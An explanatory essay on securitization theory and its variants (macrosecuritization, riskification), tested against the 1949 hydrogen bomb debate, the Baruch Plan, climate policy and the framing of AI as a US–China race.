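# Technology Risk as a Security Threat: When Security Framing Restrains and When It Fuels a Race, from Nuclear Weapons to AI

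## What does it mean to make a technology a security issue?

Securitization, a term from international relations, is the process by which people come to accept an issue as a threat to survival, so that measures outside normal politics seem justified. It applies to technologies as readily as to armies or migration. A government can handle a dangerous technology much as it handles road safety, through regulators, budgets and parliamentary debate. It can also treat the technology as a threat to survival and turn to secrecy, bans or crash programmes.

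That second course has sometimes restrained technologies and sometimes sped them up. In 1963, after years of alarm about fallout and nuclear war, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed to stop all nuclear tests except underground ones. In the 2020s, many American officials have presented artificial intelligence (AI) as a race against China, which is an argument for building it faster. Both cases raise the question of whether rival states can treat a catastrophic risk as a shared danger when they could also compete for the technology.

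### How an issue becomes a security issue

Securitization theory comes from the Copenhagen School, a group of researchers around Barry Buzan and Ole Wæver at the Copenhagen Peace Research Institute. They were responding to a dispute over what "security" should cover. Traditional analysts reserved the word for military threats to the state, while reformers wanted to include poverty, pollution and human rights. Wæver's 1995 essay *Securitization and Desecuritization* criticized both camps for assuming that security is a condition that exists before anyone talks about it and that more of it is always better. Wæver treated security as a speech act, the philosopher J. L. Austin's idea of an utterance that performs an action, such as making a promise or naming a ship. By calling a development a security problem, a state's representative claims "a special right to use whatever means are necessary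 to block it".

Buzan, Wæver and Jaap de Wilde published the full version of the theory in 1998 as *Security: A New Framework for Analysis*. In a securitizing move, an actor with standing, such as a minister or a general, declares that something threatens the existence of a referent object, the thing in need of protection. The referent object is often the state, but Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025), a short guide to the theory, also lists industries, religious communities and the planet's climate. An audience, which may be the public or other members of the elite, accepts or rejects the claim. Securitization occurs only if the audience accepts it. Acceptance legitimizes extraordinary measures, which are actions that normal political rules would not allow or prioritise. If a minister calls an encryption program a mortal danger to the nation and parliament ignores the claim, the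 minister has made a securitizing move but has not securitized the program.

Wæver compared making something a security issue to raising a bet, because a leader who claims that survival is at stake and persuades nobody loses authority as well as the argument. He interpreted the collapse of the Eastern European regimes in 1989 in this way, arguing that when the crisis came, nobody in the ruling circles would make the usual call to order.

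The 1998 book also places issues on a scale from non-politicized to securitized. The state does not deal with a non-politicized issue, and nobody debates it in public. A politicized issue needs government decisions and money, and people can bargain over it. A securitized issue is handled outside the ordinary rules. Some issues skip the politicized stage. Nuclear fission was a laboratory finding at the end of 1938 and a secret American weapons project by 1942, and the public heard of the project only after the bombing of Hiroshima in August 1945.

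Desecuritization moves an issue out of emergency treatment and back into ordinary politics. *Reconstructing desecuritisation* (2011) argues that announcing that something is no longer a threat cannot achieve this, because the announcement still uses the language of threats. The article sorts the known cases into four forms. Sometimes the parties stop describing an issue in security terms while the larger conflict continues, as in the Cold War détente of the 1970s. Sometimes they resolve the conflict itself. In other cases a new threat replaces the old one, or the issue drops out of public debate and leaves people who may still be in danger without a voice. A technology can therefore leave the security agenda without becoming safer.

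### One bomb, two descriptions

In the autumn of 1949 the American government had to decide whether to build a hydrogen bomb, then known as the "super". President Harry Truman had announced on 23 September that there had been an atomic explosion in the Soviet Union. Lewis Strauss was a member of the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian body that ran the nuclear programme. In his *Letter to President Harry S Truman* (1949), he said he believed that a memorandum he wrote after the announcement had started the debate. The commission consulted its scientific advisers.

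The General Advisory Committee (1949), chaired by the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, met at the end of October, and no member would endorse a high-priority programme to build the hydrogen bomb. They were alarmed that once a fission bomb could ignite deuterium, a cheap form of hydrogen, engineers could keep adding more to increase the blast, limited only by what an aircraft could carry. Six members wrote that such a weapon "represents a threat to the future of the human race which is intolerable". In a separate opinion, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi called its very existence a danger to humanity as a whole. This is a move towards humanity securitization, in which the referent object is humanity and the threat is the technology itself, whoever owns it.

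Their proposals fit that description. The six wanted the United States to commit unconditionally to never producing the weapon, as an example to others. Fermi and Rabi wanted the president to invite other nations to join in a pledge, and they thought the United States could probably detect a foreign test even without inspectors. The whole committee asked the government to declassify enough for the public to understand the choice.

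National securitization treats the nation, rather than humanity, as what needs protection, and usually treats a rival state, rather than the hazard itself, as the threat. Gordon Dean, another commissioner, took this view of the bomb. He argued that renouncing it meant handing the Soviet Union "a potential monopoly in this field", in an opinion that Lilienthal (1949), the commission's chairman, attached to *Development of a “Super” Bomb* when he sent it to Truman that November. In Dean's view, the danger was a Soviet bomb that America could not match, and an American bomb was protection against it. He proposed secretly approaching Moscow about international controls and, if that failed, developing the weapon, which might deter a Soviet attack. Senator Brien McMahon, in *Chairman of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy (McMahon) to President Truman*, disagreed with opponents of an all-out "crash"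 effort.

The commissioners' memorandum recorded unanimous agreement that the hydrogen bomb would release 100 to 1,000 times the energy of the Hiroshima bomb, that it had a better than even chance of working, that perhaps ten such bombs might dangerously pollute the atmosphere, and that the Soviet Union could probably build one about as fast as the United States. The commissioners also agreed that two such programmes would intensify the arms race in a new way. Even so, Lilienthal and two colleagues recommended against the bomb, while Dean and Strauss recommended trying for controls first and going ahead if necessary. Their one factual disagreement was over the weapon's military value. Lilienthal thought it would add nothing to American strength, and Dean thought it might prove decisive in a war. The split therefore came partly from how they described the bomb and partly from a military judgement.

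Neither camp kept strictly to its own description. Oppenheimer's committee appealed on behalf of humanity, but it also relied on a national deterrent. It thought the United States could safely renounce the super because the existing atomic stockpile could answer a Soviet one, and it recommended more effort on atomic weapons for the battlefield.

Truman announced his decision on 31 January 1950. The Truman Library's *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb* (1950) starts from his duty to keep the country able to defend itself "against any possible aggressor" and directs the commission to continue work on all atomic weapons, including the hydrogen bomb, until the world had a satisfactory plan for international control. The advisers had wanted restraint first, but Truman left it to be considered after an agreement. According to a later summary by Foster, the acting defence secretary,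 in *Intensification of the Thermonuclear Weapons Program*, the commission and the Department of Defense were to set the scale and pace together and start on the means of delivery at the same time.

American writing about AI pairs dangers with remedies in the same way. *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* (Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, 2025) coded twenty-five texts from government bodies, technical organisations and the press. The code for an adversary occurred with the code for militarization 18 times and with regulation once, while the code for catastrophe occurred with regulation 19 times and never with militarization. These counts are small, and they indicate which remedies writers attach to which danger, not what governments then did. Technical organisations tended to describe AI as a threat to all of humanity. Scholars call securitization on that scale macrosecuritization,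 and the political scientist Nathan Sears studied why it so often fails to make states act.

### Why Wæver wanted less security

Wæver called for "less security, more politics", partly because state elites ultimately decide what counts as a security problem, so they can use the label to take control of an issue and shut down argument about it. Communist governments in Eastern Europe did this with demands for social change. In his account, Western advocates of détente made progress by removing some of the threats those governments used as an excuse.

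Wæver also thought that the word "security" brings with it the logic of war, in which one side challenges, the other resists, and both escalate until somebody loses. That logic assumes an opponent with a will, and environmental damage has none. Framing the damage in terms of threat and defence encourages people to look abroad for the culprit and overlook their own contribution. The radioactivity that worried Oppenheimer's committee posed a similar problem, since it would have spread from American bombs as surely as from Soviet ones. Wæver preferred to treat the environment as part of economic policy, where producers and tax officials could count the costs. Olaf Corry proposed a related alternative, riskification, which means treating a danger as a long-term risk and governing the conditions behind it.

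Wæver also doubted that security could mean much when detached from the state. In 1995 he wrote that there was no tradition or established practice of non-state security to draw on. The 1998 book was more open to other referent objects, but his doubt matters for any appeal to humanity, which has no government to accept the claim or act on it.

He did accept that securitization might sometimes be necessary, for instance to keep Europe from sliding back into rivalry between its powers. Others go further and argue that climate change is grave enough to need emergency treatment. *When is securitization morally required* argues that securitization is obligatory only after feasible, less harmful measures have failed, but permissible earlier if it has the best chance of success. The permission to securitize earlier matters most for a technology that could do irreversible harm on its first failure,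 because the harm might occur before a government could try milder measures and find that they don't work.

### Where the theory is weak

The 1998 book makes securitization depend on the audience but says little about who the audience is. *‘Securitization’ revisited*, a review of the research, describes how Prime Minister Tony Blair won Parliament's formal support for invading Iraq in 2003 but not the public's moral support. Whether he had securitized Saddam Hussein's weapons depends on which audience counts. In 1949 the advisers wrote a secret report on a decision that belonged to the president, so he was arguably the only audience that mattered. Wæver has acknowledged that the concept of audience needs a better definition.

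The term "extraordinary" is no easier to define. In one passage the book defines securitization by "breaking free of rules", and in another it does not require that any emergency measure follow. *Extraordinary or Ordinary Emergency Measures* (Floyd 2016) traced this inconsistency and observed that liberal democracies seldom suspend the law when they face a threat. Instead, they pass new laws, grant new powers or work within existing legislation. Truman told an existing agency to continue work it was already doing, which on a strict test looks like ordinary administration.

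Floyd's own test is looser. A securitization succeeds when an actor identifies a threat that justifies a response, the relevant agent changes its behaviour, and the actor justifies that change by pointing to the threat. The test requires neither an audience nor an existential threat. The hydrogen bomb decision passes easily, but a great deal of routine policing may pass as well. Wæver had already raised this difficulty with another critic, asking how analysts would recognise security without its exceptional form if that form is how they recognise it.

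*Securitization and the Construction of Security* (McDonald, 2008) argues that securitization theory is too narrow in three ways. Its users study leaders' speeches and neglect images and official routines. They focus on the moment when someone declares an issue a security threat, which leaves out gradual change and the context that makes the claim persuasive. Finally, they define security only by threats, although people also use the word for things they value. Amnesty International, for example, called its campaign over abuses against Kurds in Turkey *No Security Without Human Rights*.

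The events of 1949 support the first two complaints. Secrecy rules were already shaping the debate, so the advisers had to request declassification before the president could explain the weapon to anyone. The setting also favoured one description over the other. *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*, a later history, lists the Communist coup in Czechoslovakia, the Soviet blockade of Berlin and the Communist capture of Peking, all in the two years before Truman decided. McDonald thought the theory useful as far as it went and wanted to supplement it. He conceded that studying such settings calls for loose, interpretive work, which fits poorly with a tidy list of conditions for success.

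The theory has two further limits. *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (2026), a comparison of AI policy in the United States, the European Union and China, credits it with explaining how AI reached the security agenda but finds that it does little to explain how institutions then turn an accepted threat into policy. The theory also cannot show whether a danger is real, because an audience's acceptance proves only that somebody was persuasive. Most Americans came to believe that Saddam Hussein had usable weapons of mass destruction, and he did not. Audiences can dismiss real dangers too. Truman could not have learned from analyzing speeches whether Moscow would build a hydrogen bomb regardless of what he did, or whether ten such bombs would poison the atmosphere. The commissioners were still waiting for a tentative answer to the second question when they wrote to him.

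## Why do states put the nation's safety before humanity's?

Macrosecuritization covers security claims made on behalf of an alliance, a civilisation or all of humanity. The Copenhagen School's original theory allowed for such claims, but its examples came mostly from states and nations that saw one another as threats. Buzan and Wæver (2009) argue in *Macrosecuritisation and security constellations* that this is because political communities find it easy to cast each other as dangerous, while anyone who speaks for lone individuals or for the whole world struggles to find an audience.

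The lack of an audience is probably the harder of these to overcome. A minister can warn parliament that a neighbour is arming, and parliament can fund an army, but a physicist who warns that a weapon endangers humanity has to persuade several governments separately. Each will want to know what the others intend before committing itself.

The Cold War is the standard example of a claim that succeeded on this scale. Each bloc organised itself around the belief that the other threatened its way of life. Local quarrels came second to that larger conflict, which often restrained them. Copenhagen School writers call such a set of linked securitizations a security constellation. Both blocs preached doctrines meant for everyone, but these did not unite allies equally well. Buzan and Wæver note that liberal democracies readily see one another as alike, while each communist state tends to regard itself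 as the only true one. Governments choose which of these larger causes to join, and the book *Chinese Macrosecuritization* traces Beijing's choices on the Cold War, the movement against nuclear weapons and climate change.

But during the Cold War, states faced an enemy with an army and a capital city, while anyone who wants states to unite against a weapon or a warming climate has no such enemy to point to.

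### Sears's theory

Sears (2020), in *Existential security*, argued that neither of the usual security frameworks suits human-made dangers that could bring down civilisation or, at worst, cause human extinction. "Human security" is about the safety of individuals, and "national security" about that of states. He warned that applying the national framework to such dangers could make them worse.

Sears's alternative, existential security, aims to protect humankind rather than the nation. Its core value is humanity's survival, and its timeframe spans generations. It relies on mutual restraint and resilience, whereas a national strategist would look to deterrence or superiority. Hobson and Corry later asked whether such a framework would safeguard humanity or merely globalise power. Sears gave nation states most of the responsibility, alongside global institutions, so his framework depended on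 the governments whose habits he criticised.

In his doctoral dissertation, Nathan Sears asked why states so often fail to act against threats to everyone. He defended it at the University of Toronto in October 2022 and died the following March, before he could turn it into a book (Lecavalier and Stiles, 2023, *Remembering the scholarship of Nathan Sears*).

Sears wanted to explain what he called macrosecuritization failure, which he defined narrowly. It occurs when someone with a reasonable claim to be heard presents an issue as a threat to humanity's existence and proposes extraordinary measures to address it, but states respond too weakly to reduce the danger enough. The definition excludes cases where governments ignore a crank or a warning of doom that offers no remedy.

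Sears argued that the great powers decide among themselves which of two accounts of the danger to accept, because no world body can speak and act for humanity. Humanity securitization calls for shared control and limits on what any state may do, while national securitization calls for deterrence and keeping ahead of the rival. These remedies conflict, since a government cannot hand its uranium plants to an international authority and also use them to outbuild its enemy. If the humanity account prevails, the great powers may reach a consensus and act on it, but if the national account prevails, they compete, and the danger to everyone grows or at least remains.

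Sears proposed three variables to explain which account wins.

- **The stability of the distribution of power.** If one state is rising or about to acquire a decisive weapon, a concession made today could leave either side permanently behind. Restraint costs less when nobody expects the balance to move.
- **The power and interests of domestic actors.** Scientists, generals, officials and firms all try to persuade the people who decide. Some have better access than others, and some stand to gain from a weapons programme.
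- **The beliefs of political leaders.** A president may hear that a weapon threatens humanity, repeat it in public and still fear the rival more.

Macrosecuritization fails, on this theory, when these conditions lead the great powers to fear each other more than they fear the shared danger.

### International control of atomic energy

The earliest of the three cases Sears studied in depth was the attempt to put atomic energy under international control, which he dated from 1942 to 1946. The attempt began with scientists. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr took his worries about a postwar arms race to Winston Churchill in May 1944 and to Franklin Roosevelt that August, about a year before the first bomb test. The Jeffries Report, written by scientists on the American project, likened the postwar world to two machine gunners in a small room, according to the lecture notes of Nuclear Policy 101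 (2025). By mid-1945 scientists inside the Manhattan Project were sending the government repeated warnings, and after Hiroshima they formed groups to campaign in public.

They rarely asked for a simple ban, because they also hoped for civilian benefits from atomic energy. "International control" meant regulating the whole technology, through treaties or an international organisation. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) summarises seven such proposals from July 1944 to June 1946, most of them by officials or government advisers.

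The warnings reached people in power. On 15 November 1945 Truman and the prime ministers of Britain and Canada declared that there was no defence against atomic weapons and that international control was needed to save civilisation. In December Stalin agreed to a United Nations commission on atomic energy, and the General Assembly authorised it in January 1946. International control, which had looked utopian two years earlier, was now the official policy of the only country that had the bomb.

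The American government then had to say what control would involve. A committee under Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state, and David Lilienthal, who had run the Tennessee Valley Authority, gave the drafting to a group of consultants led by Oppenheimer. The consultants rejected a system that relied on inspection alone because it would need a very large number of inspectors, no able scientist would want to do that kind of policing, and governments would resent it. They proposed instead that an international Atomic Development Authority take over atomic activities everywhere. If only the Authority could run a certain kind of plant, an inspector who found a national one would know it was a violation without having to work out what it was for.

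Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier and adviser to presidents, to present the American plan, which Baruch called "the last, best hope of earth", according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. Baruch kept most of the Acheson-Lilienthal report but changed how it dealt with violations. The report's drafters had left out enforcement because they did not want to suggest that they mistrusted the Soviet Union. Baruch insisted on "immediate and certain" punishment, according to the official history published by OSTI, an office of the US Department of Energy. He also wanted majority rule, so that no permanent member of the Security Council could use its veto to escape the penalties.

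The order of the steps mattered as much as the penalties. Under the plan, the United States would guarantee the elimination of its own stockpile only once the Authority could ensure that no other state was able to build a bomb (Carnegie Endowment, 2005). Baruch presented the plan on 14 June 1946. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, made a counterproposal, and in the following months the Soviet Union held that a ban on making and using atomic weapons should come first.

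In a speech on 29 October the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, called Baruch's plan a device for preserving the American monopoly. He added that one side's atomic bombs might meet atomic bombs "and perhaps something else" from the other. Molotov and Stalin worked on the details of their public position that autumn in cables that David Holloway discusses in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*. One of their scientific advisers, Dmitrii Skobeltsyn, had written on 12 October that the Soviet stance looked weak because it seemed to reject verification altogether. Within a month Molotov proposed, and Stalin approved, a new point calling for permanent international control with special inspection bodies.

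At the end of December ten of the commission's twelve members voted for a report that included Baruch's proposals, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The plan went no further because Moscow could veto it in the Security Council, but talks continued for more than a year. In *The Failure of the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission*, written as the commission was closing down, Shils counts two Soviet refusals of the majority's reports, in December 1946 and September 1947.

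### Where the three variables apply

The distribution of power was very unstable, because one state had the bomb and nearly everyone expected its monopoly to end. *Winning and Losing the Nuclear Peace* reports that most experts gave the Soviet Union four or five years to catch up. The prominent exceptions were Vannevar Bush and General Leslie Groves, who had helped oversee the American project. The Soviet test came about four years after Hiroshima. Any agreement therefore had to say who would give something up first. Baruch's sequence required the Soviet Union to open its industry and abandon its own programme while America still had bombs. Under the Soviet sequence, America would have had to give up its weapons before anyone could check what was going on inside the Soviet Union. A reasonably cautious government could have refused either one without wanting an arms race. The disagreement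 outlasted the Baruch Plan. A Soviet directive of November 1948, summarised in the Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*, dismissed a proposed quota system for atomic production as useless without a prohibition of the weapons.

The scientists' influence at home rose and then fell. Oppenheimer's group, who had been laboratory staff a year before, wrote the substance of American policy in early 1946. They lost control of it when Truman appointed Baruch, who feared that their published report would limit his options. They were also divided, since some wanted world government and others wanted a workable scheme for uranium. Zaidi and Dafoe find that many of the officials who backed international control did so for cautious or cynical reasons, so their support was fragile. On the Soviet side, Skobeltsyn could improve the negotiating position, but nothing in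 the cables suggests that he or anyone else was arguing with Stalin about whether to build the bomb.

Stalin's beliefs are the easiest to document because he acted on them early. He started a crash programme in August 1945, four months before he agreed to the UN commission. Forty years later, Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would not have given up his own bomb and knew that Truman would not give up his. Gromyko had played a leading part in these events, so the date of the crash programme is better evidence than his memory. Truman's beliefs are harder to establish, because he signed the November declaration but also chose a negotiator who toughened the plan. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that by mid-1946 his administration had given up whatever hope it had in international control. At about that time, Baruch appealed to humanity at the UN, telling delegates they had to choose "between the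 quick and the dead", but his plan let the United States keep its bomb until the last stage.

All three variables therefore pointed towards failure. This fits Sears's theory, but makes the case a poor test of which variable mattered. Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined", because growing mistrust and conflicting interests around the world would probably have made the talks fail anyway. They also warn that the episode is a single observation, and that historians know much less about Soviet decisions than American ones. A friendlier Baruch might have prolonged the negotiations, but it is hard to see how he would have stopped a programme that was already under way.

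### Why the weapons stayed

Sears's theory explains why states did not control the bomb when it was new. It explains less well why they kept it for eighty years, including periods when the great powers got on fairly well. *Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026), an article in the *European Journal of International Relations*, extends his argument to cover this.

The article starts with the disagreement in 1945 over whether the bomb threatened all of humanity and whether it called for extraordinary measures. Leading scientists and quite a few politicians believed it did. Truman was half persuaded, and Stalin seems never to have considered the idea. This is a case of the Collingridge dilemma: a technology is easiest to control when it is new and nobody yet knows what it will do. By the time most people accepted the danger, governments had built armed forces, alliances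 and strategies around nuclear weapons, and removing the weapons had become expensive and risky.

Many people believe that nuclear weapons make major war rarer but far worse if it comes. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of nuclear war is a constant 0.5% a year. The chance of at least one war in *n* years is then 1 − 0.995ⁿ, or 2% over a four-year presidential term, 39% over a century and 92% over five centuries. A president who wants to get through one term safely may accept that risk to avoid conventional war. Each successor faces the same odds and can make the same choice, until the war happens. People alive now get most of the benefit, while most of the expected harm falls on foreigners and people not yet born. Matthew Rendall's *Nuclear weapons and intergenerational exploitation* makes a similar argument, that deterrence gives the living a better chance of dying in bed at the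 expense of those who come after.

Voters can produce the same result without being this calculating. Surveys have found that many Americans and Russians think nuclear war has a sizable chance of killing them, yet few name it as one of their country's biggest problems. In 1986 Howard Schuman and his colleagues suggested that this was because respondents placed nuclear war in the distant future, while unemployment and inflation were happening now, and because they did not think they could do anything about nuclear war.

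Under this part of the argument, a government could trust its neighbours completely and still put off disarmament for another year. Better relations between great powers, which Sears hoped for, may therefore come too late if the weapons have already become part of ordinary life. The argument is weakest where it assumes that the yearly risk of nuclear war is low. Nobody knows that risk, and if it were 5%, keeping the weapons would look like a bad bargain even to a president with one term to serve.

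### Does the theory explain failure?

One of Sears's claims is close to true by definition, because a historian can always say that states that refused to control a dangerous weapon feared their rivals more than the weapon. That explains the refusal only if budgets, appointments or private papers from before it show that states ranked the threats this way. Stalin's crash programme is evidence of this kind. The American evidence is more mixed. Truman's public statements put humanity first in late 1945, and his government lost hope as relations with Moscow got worse, so national framing may have resulted from the quarrel as much as it caused it.

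Florian Rabitz, who works in the rationalist tradition of international relations, offers a rival explanation that does not depend on framing. He argues that new technologies create a severe collective action problem because their effects are uncertain and some states have much more capacity than others. The problem eases with time, but by then the technology is locked in. This explanation predicts the failure of 1946 about as well as Sears's does, but the two differ over whether persuasion could have changed anything. Sears holds that leaders in the same material position might act differently if they held other beliefs or if scientists had more influence. For Rabitz, the position itself largely determines what leaders do. Deciding between them would require two cases with similar balances of power in which different arguments won, and the atomic case is only one.

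Sears considered about ten cases in all, including his three main ones. He classed nuclear proliferation, biological weapons, nuclear winter and the ozone hole as at least partial successes, and international control of atomic energy, global warming, the movement to prohibit nuclear weapons, AI, the climate emergency and biodiversity loss as failures. Four of the ten concern nuclear weapons and two concern the climate, so there are fewer than ten independent tests. He also included only dangers that a credible speaker had already called a threat to humanity, which leaves out dangers that nobody raised and agreements that states reached for other reasons.

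The coding is also open to dispute. In his tribute *Nathan Sears*, Haydn Belfield (2023) asked whether the Biological Weapons Convention should count as a success when the Soviet Union cheated and built the largest germ weapons programme in history. He also suggested that limits on anti-ballistic missiles belonged on the list as an excellent example of great-power cooperation. The biological case matters most, because it is the only success among the three cases that Sears studied closely. If it is recoded as a failure, he has no closely studied success to compare the failures with, and failures alone cannot show what causes failure. Sears's definition requires a response sufficient to reduce the danger, and a treaty that a signatory secretly breaks on that scale hardly meets it, even if, as a defender could argue, the great powers did reach a consensus that one of them later betrayed.

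Under that definition, an analyst must know how large the danger was and what would have reduced it before calling a response insufficient. Securitization theory was designed to avoid such judgements. Sears had good reasons to make them, since a theory of human survival is of little use without a way to distinguish real threats from imaginary ones. But two people who disagree about how dangerous AI is will classify the same government's policy differently, and the theory gives them no way to settle the disagreement.

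The opposition between the nation and humanity may also be too sharp. Lewis-Jones (2025), in *Addressing Humanity’s failure to establish Existential Security*, builds on Sears but argues that existential security will succeed only if states present it as part of their own national security. He sees no contradiction in principle, since a nuclear war that ended civilisation would end the nation too. If he is right, it is a mistake to look for governments that put humanity before the nation, and better to ask when they come to see both as threatened together. The strongest evidence against Sears would be a case in which rival powers accepted deep and lasting restraint while each justified it at home purely by its own safety. A great-power consensus that a danger threatened everyone, followed by years of inaction, would also count against Sears, who holds that consensus makes the difference.

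### Artificial intelligence as a case

AI, from 2014 onward, was the third case that Sears studied in depth, and he classed it as a failure. Some experts had warned that AI could threaten humanity's existence, but the great powers mostly treated it as a source of national strength and reached no consensus on the danger. The rivalry between the United States and China was central to his account. Sears treated the case as unfinished. He completed the dissertation a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so his verdict predates any serious response by governments and most of the public argument about AI and human extinction.

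His variables carry over to AI, and the balance of power looks at least as unsettled as it did in 1946. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) point out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, so rivals are likely to disagree about who is ahead. They add that AI systems that improve their successors could give one state a decisive lead very quickly. Zaidi and Dafoe note that extra nuclear weapons add little once a country can be sure of striking back after an attack, whereas AI has no obvious point at which more stops being useful, so a state that stops appears to give up more.

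The important domestic actors in AI differ from those in the early nuclear programmes, which governments owned. Private companies build most advanced AI and would keep developing the science whatever governments did. There has also been no event like Hiroshima to shape leaders' beliefs about AI. Its accident risks are harder to picture than a destroyed city, and people may have to decide on controls before anything comparable happens.

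Nobody yet has a superintelligent system, meaning one far more capable than people, so no state has a stockpile to give up. That would make it easier than in 1946 to avoid the dispute between Baruch and Gromyko over whether controls or disarmament should come first. Agreeing on inspection would be harder. Outsiders can detect a nuclear test, and the supply chain for bomb materials is narrow enough to police without much disruption to industry. AI is already used throughout the economy, so governments would have to find a way to monitor the dangerous part of it without inspecting everything else.

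## How does treating a danger as a risk differ from treating it as a threat?

Regulators of medicines and aircraft already separate the dangerous parts of a technology from the rest without declaring an emergency. They accept that some danger will remain, set safety margins and keep monitoring the technology. Olaf Corry's concept of riskification describes this way of governing and distinguishes it from securitization.

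Corry (2012), in *Securitisation and 'riskification'*, responded to writers who held that risk had become the new security. They argued that governments had extended emergency politics to dangers that were merely possible and often less than existential, and had made the exceptional measures permanent. Corry thought this conflated two kinds of politics. He kept the Copenhagen School's meaning of securitization and called the politics of risk "riskification".

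### Direct causes and background conditions

Threat politics targets a direct cause of harm and defends something against it. Risk politics deals with the conditions that make the harm possible, which Corry calls its constitutive causes. In a city fire, for example, an arsonist is a direct cause, and the police can catch him. Closely packed wooden houses are a condition that lets any fire spread, whoever starts it. The police can finish their job, but a building code has to stay in force for as long as people build, and some houses will still burn.

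Corry defines riskification as "a plan of action to govern the conditions of possibility for harm" (quoted in Morsut and Engen, 2023, *Interfacing risk logic, riskification, and risk governance*). Unlike a threat, a risk does not have to be existential. Governments make the vulnerable thing more resilient and rely on long-term planning rather than emergency measures. They justify this by the precautionary principle, roughly the idea that uncertainty about a serious harm is no excuse for waiting. Because a country's own conduct can be among the conditions that make harm possible, risk politics avoids one fault that Wæver found in security talk, the habit of looking abroad for someone to blame.

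Morsut and Engen point out that Corry never identifies who turns an issue into a risk. They infer that it must be officials and experts with enough standing to make precautions legitimate. The table follows that inference.

| | Danger as a threat | Danger as a risk |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | A direct source of harm, often an enemy | Conditions that make harm possible, including one's own conduct |
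| Time horizon | Short and urgent, until the threat is gone | Long, with no clear end |
| Measures | Defence, secrecy, emergency powers | Precaution, safety margins, monitoring, resilience |
| Who decides | Leaders and security agencies, if an audience accepts their claim | Regulators, scientists and other experts |
| Typical failure | Overreaction, or fighting the symptoms | Doing too little, or controls that never end |

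### What governments did about climate change

Corry used climate change as his own test, rereading the literature that claimed governments had securitized it and arguing that risk politics described the case better. He has a strong case if securitization requires emergency measures. In *Emergency measures?*, McDonald (2024) says these might include a worldwide ban on mining, trading or using fossil fuels, sanctions or military action against heavy emitters, or an institution with the power to police climate commitments, none of which governments had adopted.

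Threat framing did have effects, mostly in defence ministries. In 2007 CNA, an American research organisation that works for the military, called climate change a serious threat to the country's security because it could make unstable regions worse and lead to violence and terrorism. This describes the danger as conflict, so the remedies are aid, peacekeeping and military planning, which have little to do with cutting emissions. In *What's at Stake in Securitising Climate Change?*, von Lucke, Diez and Wellmann (2013) concluded that such arguments had produced a "climatisation" of the defence, military and development sectors but had not improved climate policy. They did credit the framing with getting the attention of people who would otherwise have ignored the subject, including in American debates and at the UN Security Council.

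Britain has treated climate change in both ways. The government's 1994 climate programme aimed to cut emissions, and the Climate Change Act of 2008 set a target of cutting them by 80% by 2050. After a run of floods, storms and a heatwave, attention moved towards coping with the effects. For *Implications of transforming climate change risks into security risks*, Chmutina, Fussey and colleagues studied 70 policy and parliamentary documents and ran an eight-hour focus group in January 2015 with 23 security experts and senior policymakers. When asked what had influenced security, the participants raised climate change unprompted, but said that policy had changed in response to particular floods and storms, not the slow warming behind them. Meanwhile, the government was cutting subsidies for renewable energy and schemes for energy efficiency.

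Flooding appeared in Britain's national risk matrix and climate change did not, partly because the National Risk Assessment looked five years ahead while the country's climate assessment looked as far as 2100.

In *Understanding variation in national climate change adaptation*, Rhinard, Morsut and colleagues (2024) found governments in Norway, Sweden and the Netherlands treating adaptation as a security risk while presenting it as "business as usual".

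This is roughly what Corry's theory predicts, since officials set up standing programmes and declared no emergency. But weak flood defences and greenhouse gas emissions are both conditions that make harm possible, and the theory does not predict which of them a government will work on. The British government focused increasingly on flood defences, which were visible and cheaper to deal with. It might have done so however it described the problem.

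### Where the two run together

McDonald's comparison of climate change with terrorism poses a bigger problem for Corry. Both dangers were uncertain, and politicians discussed both in terms of risk, precaution and prevention. In the United States, Britain and Australia after 2001, terrorism led to two wars, wider surveillance and new police powers. Climate change got a brief mention in the American security strategy of 2002 and none in the British and Australian defence papers of 2003. Vice President Dick Cheney reasoned that if there was a 1% chance that Pakistani scientists were helping al-Qaeda to get a nuclear weapon, the government had to "treat it as a certainty" when deciding how to respond. He was using probability, the language of risk, to justify emergency action.

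Von Lucke and colleagues argue that when people describe a risk as so catastrophic that they must avoid it no matter what it takes, they are treating it as a security threat, whatever word they use. This preserves the distinction between risk and threat, but if an analyst identifies a threat framing by the drastic measures attached to it, the framing cannot also explain why those measures were drastic. McDonald instead looks for the explanation mainly in the ideology of the leaders, and also in how immediate each danger seemed and whether a state could act against it alone.

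Lockdowns during the COVID-19 pandemic are also hard to classify. Morsut and Engen offer them as an example of riskification, because the authorities explained them openly and the public accepted them. But ordering people to stay at home is surely an extraordinary measure.

Cases like these have led several writers to loosen Corry's division. Von Lucke and colleagues treat threat and risk as two ends of a continuum, both inside a broader idea of securitization in which the danger need not be immediate or existential. Odeyemi (2021), in *Conceptualising climate‐riskification for analysing climate security*, keeps riskification and adapts it to climate change, but accepts that the two logics intersect, so a speaker can use both. He studied formal debates in the UN Security Council and concluded that riskification had taken place there. In December 2021, according to a United Nations meeting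 summary, Niger and Ireland put forward a draft resolution to make climate-related security risk a central part of the UN's conflict-prevention strategies. The phrase "security risk" combines both vocabularies, but the Council failed to agree on the draft, according to a later United Nations summary.

Corry's narrower use of "securitization" seems more useful for studying technology, because a broader one would also cover aviation safety. But his critics are right that a single policy can treat a danger as both a risk and a threat, and that politicians can switch between the two without changing their words.

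Two further objections apply even when risk politics works as intended. It aims to bring a danger down to a tolerable level, and von Lucke and colleagues ask for whom that level is tolerable. Rich countries dominate the debate on climate security, while poor people in developing countries suffer the worst effects first. A rich government could judge the risk acceptable once it had kept distant conflicts from spreading, even if emissions were still rising.

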